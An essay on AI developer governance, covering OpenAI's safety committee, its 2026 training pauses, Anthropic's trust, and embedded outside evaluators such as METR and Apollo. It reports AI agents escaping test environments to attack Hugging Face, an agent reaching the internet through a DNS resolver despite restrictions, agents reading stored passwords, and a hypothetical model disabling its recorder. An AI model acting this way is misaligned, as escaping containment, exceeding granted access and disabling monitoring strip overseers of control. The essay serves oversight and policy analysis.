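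Companies controlled by one person may be no less able to bear short-term safety costs. Mark Zuckerberg could postpone a Meta model for two months, and investors could not vote him out for it. He could also release it over the objections of his whole safety staff. The outcome depends on the judgement of one person, who often also has the most to gain from an early release.

Two of these developers' histories suggest that legal safeguards are hard to add or keep once a company needs a lot of money. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. xAI was founded as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the following year.

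Alibaba's partnership resembles Anthropic's trust in form, because existing partners choose new ones and can nominate most of the board. It is nearly the opposite in substance, because the partners are mainly managers who must own Alibaba stock, and the arrangement protects management from outside stockholders. A self-selecting group that controls the board can therefore protect whatever its members value. Unlike the American developers, Alibaba also faces Chinese regulators who can refuse to register a public chatbot, though they pay close attention to political content as well as safety.

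### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

The dispute between Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever over sales in Israeli settlements suggests that directors without a financial stake may cost investors a great deal and still fail to protect the mission. Unilever overrode the directors, and their position has weakened further since then. In December 2025 the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits that forced out the independent board's chair.

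An AI developer's guardian could fail in the same way. If it blocked a model and the company lost customers, the people who could overrule it might allow the release and then reduce the guardian's powers. Investors would have lost money for a few weeks of public safety, and the next guardian would be more reluctant to block a model.

One reply is that Unilever had far more power than Anthropic's investors have. It owned all of Ben & Jerry's and could sign a contract without the directors' approval. Anthropic's largest outside investors hold stock without votes, and the public cannot win a general vote. The founders are closer to Unilever's position because they help run the company and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. At OpenAI, anyone who wanted to take away the SSC's power would have to deal with two attorneys general as well as the nonprofit.

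The disputes would also differ because Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on a political conflict, which was unrelated to the safety of the ice cream. A guardian that delayed a model because the model had disabled its monitoring would be responding to a product defect, and customers might be grateful. The comparison is more worrying for a developer that bears only 20% of the harm from an accident, because its guardian would impose a real loss on investors.

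Investors can also decide in advance whether to accept that risk. Anthropic warned ordinary stockholders in its filing that they would generally be unable to affect any vote, and they bought the shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that sell stock with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. Stockholders with little voting power can evidently still earn good returns. But the people with the extra votes at those companies were usually founders who owned a lot of stock, so the figures are weak evidence about trustees who own none. Strong companies may also find it easier to persuade investors to accept fewer votes.

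Rogoff argued that an overseer can also be useful if overruling it takes time. The procedure for overruling Anthropic's trust therefore matters as much as who may start it. If the founders and employees could overrule the trust in a weekend, the protection it provides would depend on their restraint.

### Trustees who choose each other

The other objection to Anthropic's trust is that its members answer to nobody. According to Zinner, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that it operated under undisclosed terms. The people who would be hurt by an unsafe model cannot vote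 on the trustees or remove a careless one.

Self-selection can also change the trustees' expertise. In a 2023 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who helped to design the trust described its trustees as experts in AI and ethics. Lichtenberg reports that by October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with a fifth seat vacant. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not a safety one. These trustees could tell whether a board was asking serious questions, but they might need help to judge whether the recorder test was alarming.

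Some of the trustees' insulation from investors and executives is deliberate, because the trust would offer little protection from investors who chose its trustees and could not supervise executives who did. Central bankers are insulated from voters for a similar reason, but elected governments choose them for fixed terms and legislatures can question them in public. Anthropic's trustees have faced much less of this questioning.

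Trustees serve one-year terms, which is a mild check because the other trustees can decline to reappoint them. The founders' power to overrule the trust with the employees' help is a stronger check, but it makes the trustees answerable to insiders rather than to the public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. The report goes beyond what Delaware law requires and gives outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct, though the company still assesses itself.

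Like Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's nonprofit directors are not elected by the public, but an attorney general who thought they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission could take them to court. Anthropic could reduce this difference in accountability without giving investors more power. It could publish the full trust agreement, let an outside body such as a university or public agency nominate one trustee, and require the trustees to explain each year how they had judged the directors they elected. Having to give that explanation would give trustees a reason to look into what had happened under those directors.

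## What boards and executives at AI developers have done when safety was costly

OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal authority when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but five days later he was set to return. Since then the company's overseers have delayed individual models, and its executives have twice paused training of its most advanced models.

### A board that lost its staff

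Four of OpenAI's six directors decided to remove Sam Altman as chief executive: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had promised the company about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. The directors reinstated him, and three of the four left the board.

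OpenAI board member Helen Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A charity's director can defend that view, but destroying OpenAI would probably not have protected anyone. The same researchers would have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule the executives.

Altman's dismissal is weak evidence about whether boards will accept safety costs, because no release was at stake. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would have made it hard for the board to judge any release.

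Employees who rebel when a board fires a popular chief executive and puts a lucrative share sale at risk might still accept a two-month delay to fix a model, especially if their own tests had found the flaw. The directors also never told staff what Altman had done wrong, whereas a board that delays a model can show staff the test results.

### The committee's two formal delays

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release without dismissing anyone. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about its use of this power in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employees, quotes him as saying that the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its frequent requests for more information before a final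 review had also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that a mission guardian has made an AI developer accept a safety cost. The committee would not have needed to request a delay that executives already planned, so the two models would probably have come out sooner without its request. If a two-month delay costs $600 million, each week costs about $70 million.

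But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee's judgement, or because the delays cost little. Kolter testified under oath, but his account also helped OpenAI's defence, since the company needed to show that its nonprofit still had real control.

### What OpenAI gave up in the first pause

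In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety.

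A second problem emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. A model at this level, the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework, could, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI suspended any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

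OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Forlini that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power. The lasting expense may be larger, since OpenAI now has other AI systems monitor its models during training and testing. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. The company said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

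OpenAI kept working on customers' products throughout, so it mostly gave up research time rather than current sales. It released Astra in early September, about four weeks after the warning. Nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out, so the delay could have been anywhere from nothing to about four weeks.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Stopping the evaluation then would have been far less disruptive than suspending a large part of the company's research in July. But, as is usual with early warnings, it would have meant interrupting work over a danger that staff did not yet understand.

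### Whether the safety framework made a difference

OpenAI had already committed to something like the August restrictions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of this requirement. Staff who wanted to slow down therefore only had to show that the model might have reached the critical level.

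The framework was much less useful for deciding when to resume research. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. It had not done so when Astra arrived. Executives therefore had to design the safeguards while research was on hold, then judge for themselves whether they were good enough, even though a company losing money every day it waits is badly placed to make that judgement.

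### The second pause

The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It used a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

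OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models without giving a date for resuming. It also stopped training the model involved and planned to start again with better alignment methods. This was a clearer sacrifice than the pause, because the company could not recover the computing power already used to train that model. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

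Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another model with a critical cybersecurity rating four days after announcing the training pause. A company loses fairly little revenue by pausing training when it has finished models ready to sell. It loses more later if rivals have used the time to get ahead. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since said that pausing hurt the company competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

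OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. In the argument over the model that switches off its recorder, the people who wanted to proceed would then have to show that they had the danger under control, and the engineers would no longer have to prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases of this kind.

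### Who ordered the pauses

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI's executives, rather than the SSC, decided on the two pauses. The company's August announcement describes the decisions at length without mentioning the SSC. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the recommendations, and the SSC oversees what they decide. In September, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, said publicly that the most capable models would stay switched off until the company had strengthened its systems. The SSC may have pressed for either pause in private.

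The SSC could probably have ordered a pause in training itself. Its express power is to halt a release, but it also oversees how the company develops models, and that role could reasonably be read to include stopping a training run. No public case has tested this. The distinction matters because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI had released anything the committee could block.

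### Whether the committee has enough help

Not For Private Gain questions whether the SSC has the resources to oversee the company, because its members are part-time directors with no publicly known staff of their own. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people to give away its money but had not appointed a chief executive. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

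A committee without staff depends on the company's own safety teams, and OpenAI's were changing. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. Directors who learned about models mainly from these teams would have had good reason to want another source.

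Some of the directors also have reasons to favour speed. Not For Private Gain found that two new members of both OpenAI boards run companies that are important OpenAI customers. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) adds that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A director who hoped to spend the proceeds on curing diseases might hesitate to approve a long delay for safety.

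Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, about a week after Astra's release. His appointment addresses part of the criticism. At OpenAI, he helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback, then left to study whether AI systems might endanger their makers. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment also fulfils OpenAI's promise to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

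Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that neither the industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. A director with these views is unlikely to dismiss the recorder test as a minor fault. He also said that the other committee members were taking the problem seriously, which is some evidence that they don't merely approve what executives want. But one part-time expert cannot read every test result, and his appointment gave the committee no staff.

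Outsiders have little other information about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the SSC as having the final say over releases, including Astra's. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the escapes and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and the first was due about a year after its October 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain wants that report to explain each delay the committee has ordered and describe the help the committee receives.

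### Anthropic withdraws one promise and keeps another

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to do this unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic's revised policy separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

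Kaplan's reasoning applies more to a general pause than to repairing one flawed model, and Anthropic can still choose to delay a release for repairs. But customers and the public can no longer rely on a promise made in advance, which is most useful when keeping it has become expensive.

Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had already chosen some of the directors. The Trust therefore had an opportunity to object. The board could have kept the promise, without any immediate sacrifice, until a model required the company to act on it.

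In the same week, Anthropic refused to drop its demand for assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government then designated it a supply-chain risk, which discouraged other military contractors from using Claude. Company executives told a court that the government's actions could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales in 2026. A federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional in August, but an appeals court upheld another in September.

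Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the refusal, and neither the trust nor an independent director needed to force it. Anthropic recovered some of the cost when Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, but the new subscribers could not have immediately replaced billions of dollars in sales. Because Anthropic stood to lose so much, the decision is better evidence of its leaders' convictions than most of their public statements. The refusal had less effect on what the military could do, because OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

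In April 2026, Anthropic also kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. It first released the model to selected companies so that they could repair their software. A shortage of computing power could have encouraged the same choice, since a large model is expensive to offer to everyone.

### Asking everyone to slow down

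In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, explaining that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's and Meta's systems had also been involved in security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman supported him.

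A developer gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown until rivals accept, but the call may still be sincere, since offering to slow down only if others do is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma. At a staff meeting, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI later proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed levels of capability before going further, though it left open exactly where the first level should be.

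Competition law is one obstacle to a joint pause, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call helped to prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Governments could remove this risk by ordering or authorising a joint pause, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". A board that accepts a conditional pause may therefore expose its company to a lawsuit it would not face for pausing alone.

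### What Anthropic's new investors accepted

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.4 trillion, even though its directors can legally give up profit and its founders can outvote other stockholders. Investors may be willing to accept occasional delays, perhaps because they think careful companies will last longer. Or they may doubt that Anthropic will ever delay anything important, and so expect its mission to have little effect on profit. Anthropic's first unprofitable delay as a listed company would help to distinguish these explanations, because investors who had not expected such a delay would sell.

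The day before the listing, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited the promise withdrawn in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories had no vote on Anthropic's board and no formal way to delay the sale, but they could make researchers less willing to work there. Similar pressure had influenced OpenAI's directors in 2023.

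### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not announced pauses like OpenAI's. Careful companies may have fewer problems to announce, and a company can delay a model without telling anyone. According to Rep. Lieu's office, Meta did have a problem when one of its models under development hacked another organisation's system, after an outside testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access.

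In an older example of restraint, Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it to the public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google executives told staff that a large company had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Google still announced its own public chatbot the following February. It had no mission guardian in either period, so neither decision depended on one. Google waited while delay seemed to do its business little harm and stopped waiting when a rival began to attract its users, much as the racing model predicts.

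xAI gave up a popular feature of its chatbot Grok only after people had been hurt and governments had acted. In January 2026, users of Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images appeared. X first limited image generation to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes.

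### Why the companies accepted the costs

| Decision | Who made it | Could a board or guardian have forced it? | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI formally delays two models | The SSC | Yes | Earlier releases |
| OpenAI pauses training twice in 2026 | Probably the executives | Probably, though nobody has tested the SSC's power over training | Shorter pauses, since OpenAI had to secure its own systems |
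| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone | The executives, with the board's approval | The board could have kept the promise | The promise would have lasted until it became expensive |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | The executives | The board could have ordered a refusal or a settlement | The military would have had Claude as well as OpenAI's models |
| Google holds back its chatbot until 2023 | The executives | Alphabet's board could have | An earlier launch |

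Governance is the most likely explanation only for the SSC's two delays. OpenAI had several other reasons to pause, and self-interest may have been enough. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to the company's research systems and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. A company whose models can break into its own computers bears much more of the danger than it would if the models threatened only outsiders. Even a board that cared only about profit would want to regain control of them.

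Lawmakers were also applying pressure. Rep. Lieu's office was promoting a bill for an AI "kill switch" in the week before OpenAI's August announcement. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) connects the announcement with a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders. But OpenAI had begun restricting its research immediately after the Hugging Face attack, so pressure from lawmakers better explains why the company publicised the pause than why it paused.

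California's safety law, SB 53, probably wasn't why OpenAI slowed Astra either. The law penalizes a large developer for breaking its published framework, but OpenAI had written a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with it. Not For Private Gain found that this newer document leaves out the commitment to stop development when a model becomes critically dangerous. OpenAI slowed Astra under its older, stricter framework, which the law was less likely to enforce. Lawsuits from the victims of OpenAI's agents were a more immediate legal danger.

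A shortage of computing power may have reduced how much OpenAI lost by pausing. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September, so any chips that the later pause freed could have served paying customers. But saving computing power was probably not the main reason for the pause, because OpenAI chose a monitoring system that uses about 20% more of it.

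The convictions of leaders and staff are the hardest explanation to isolate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued publicly for more caution, former researchers were issuing warnings, and some employees had resigned. Employees had threatened to leave in 2023 to restore a chief executive and protect a share sale, and three years later some were making the same threat to ask for more safety. Staff pressure can therefore help or hinder a board that wants to delay, depending on what employees believe about the danger.

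Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the strongest evidence that conviction can lead a developer to bear the costs of safety, because the company risked billions of dollars over uses of its models that the government had not made illegal. No AI developer has yet disclosed a case in which a board or guardian imposed a delay that executives openly opposed, which would be the strongest evidence that governance can have the same effect.

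## Outside assessments of AI developers and the laws that require audits

A board that might overrule its executives needs information the executives don't control. Outside assessors could supply it, and in 2026 some AI developers began to let them work inside the company. Most of these assessments are voluntary, and the developers choose the assessors.

### How much confidence an audit can give

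In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company | Whether a particular AI system has certain properties, if the company has been honest | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier developers |
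| 2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Deeper checks of systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

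In the case of the model that switches off its recorder, a level 1 auditor might test the finished model and read the developer's summary of its own tests, but could easily miss the bad runs if the summary left them out. A level 2 auditor could read the original records and ask the engineers what they had told the executives. The auditor would need level 4 access to be confident that nobody had removed the worst records beforehand. Two rivals that agreed to pause together would want something close to level 4, because each would gain from cheating.

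Audits of AI developers also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes a model or the software around it. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, further reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated checks for whatever changes daily. The auditor would also list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped holding.

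### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Much of the public record of outside assessments comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and investigates how developers control them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the dangers of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It has since examined Anthropic's own risk reports in more detail.

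Anthropic's February 2026 report included a section on AI systems that automate AI research, but METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people tend to answer such questions unreliably.

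Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its reasons were that the models probably could not do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage if such misalignment existed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

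That endorsement is weaker than it appears. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance lasts only until Anthropic trains a more capable one. The argument for a costly delay would then depend on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found least convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. But that version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or investor who read only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions.

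### When most of the evidence is secret

METR had far more access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish much less of what it saw. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

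Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take less care when they learn how close their rivals are. A company that has found a faster way to do research also has a commercial reason to keep it private. But readers of the assessment cannot tell whether METR weighed the evidence well, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

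Alongside that study, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Thresholds are supposed to settle in advance when a company must take more care. If the company and an outside expert can disagree about whether a model has crossed one, executives can still choose the cheaper answer.

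These reviews suggest that giving assessors more access can reduce how much of their findings is made public. Anthropic had nothing it wanted to remove when assessors saw only a report, but when they saw the company's research, it removed most of what had persuaded them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the board an unredacted version, which would avoid part of this problem because directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

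### Assessors inside Anthropic

Until recently, most outside testers received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a British organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that the danger depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model.

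In September 2026 Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. An evaluator with this access could learn about the recorder test while the engineers were still arguing over it and a delay was possible.

Anthropic began with METR. It gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the October review. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without the company's consent, though Anthropic can still require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

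In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological dangers, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and tell the public what they conclude.

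The arrangement with Accenture involves the most money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. When the companies announced the partnership, there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

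Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture recommended a two-month delay, its consultants might have to explain it to their clients.

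On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside assessments. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. A firm of Accenture's size can meet those criteria more easily because it has many other sources of income.

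### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task.

- Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine human control, and test whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
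- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but OpenAI grants access according to each assessor's task. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and sees value in their questions, but agrees that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

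The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to have six people there for four months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A six-week visit might end before the recorder problem appeared, but a permanent team would be there for every release.

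Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing the offer suggests independence, but an assessor that might receive another has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

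A developer can limit what assessors publish without controlling their conclusions, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI show. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's findings, but it may not ask for an omission simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the omissions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

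Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the model switched off its recorder and that executives have decided to release it anyway. Apollo could find in the logs that the recorder was switched off, but the executives might have discussed their decision without writing it down. If OpenAI declined to confirm the decision, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that some information was missing, but not that the executives had known about the recorder.

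| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR's donors, though METR accepts free use of models | Its conclusions, without a veto; Anthropic can remove some sensitive details |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic | No agreed standard when the partnership began |
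| Apollo at OpenAI | Limited to the task, for six people over four months | Apollo's general policy is to charge the developer a market rate | Two reports, with limits on confidential evidence and staff interviews |

No developer is publicly known to have given any of these assessors the power to stop training or block a release. The open letter does not ask for that power either. It asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board, which could use its existing authority.

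### Whether the assessors are independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Amodei's promise within days, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to oversee the company. Amodei had compared the arrangement with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

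The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because a developer that let METR in voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement, and METR's staff know this. The later promise not to veto METR's conclusions has some value, since METR could publish one damaging report before losing its access, but it is less useful for the next report because METR may no longer have access by then.

Gyges points out that METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. The banking comparison supports this objection, since even about 65 resident examiners missed JPMorgan Chase's disastrous trades. METR says it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can now afford to hire. But even with money, it takes time to build a staff that can find a hidden flaw in a new model, especially when AI developers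 compete to hire the same people.

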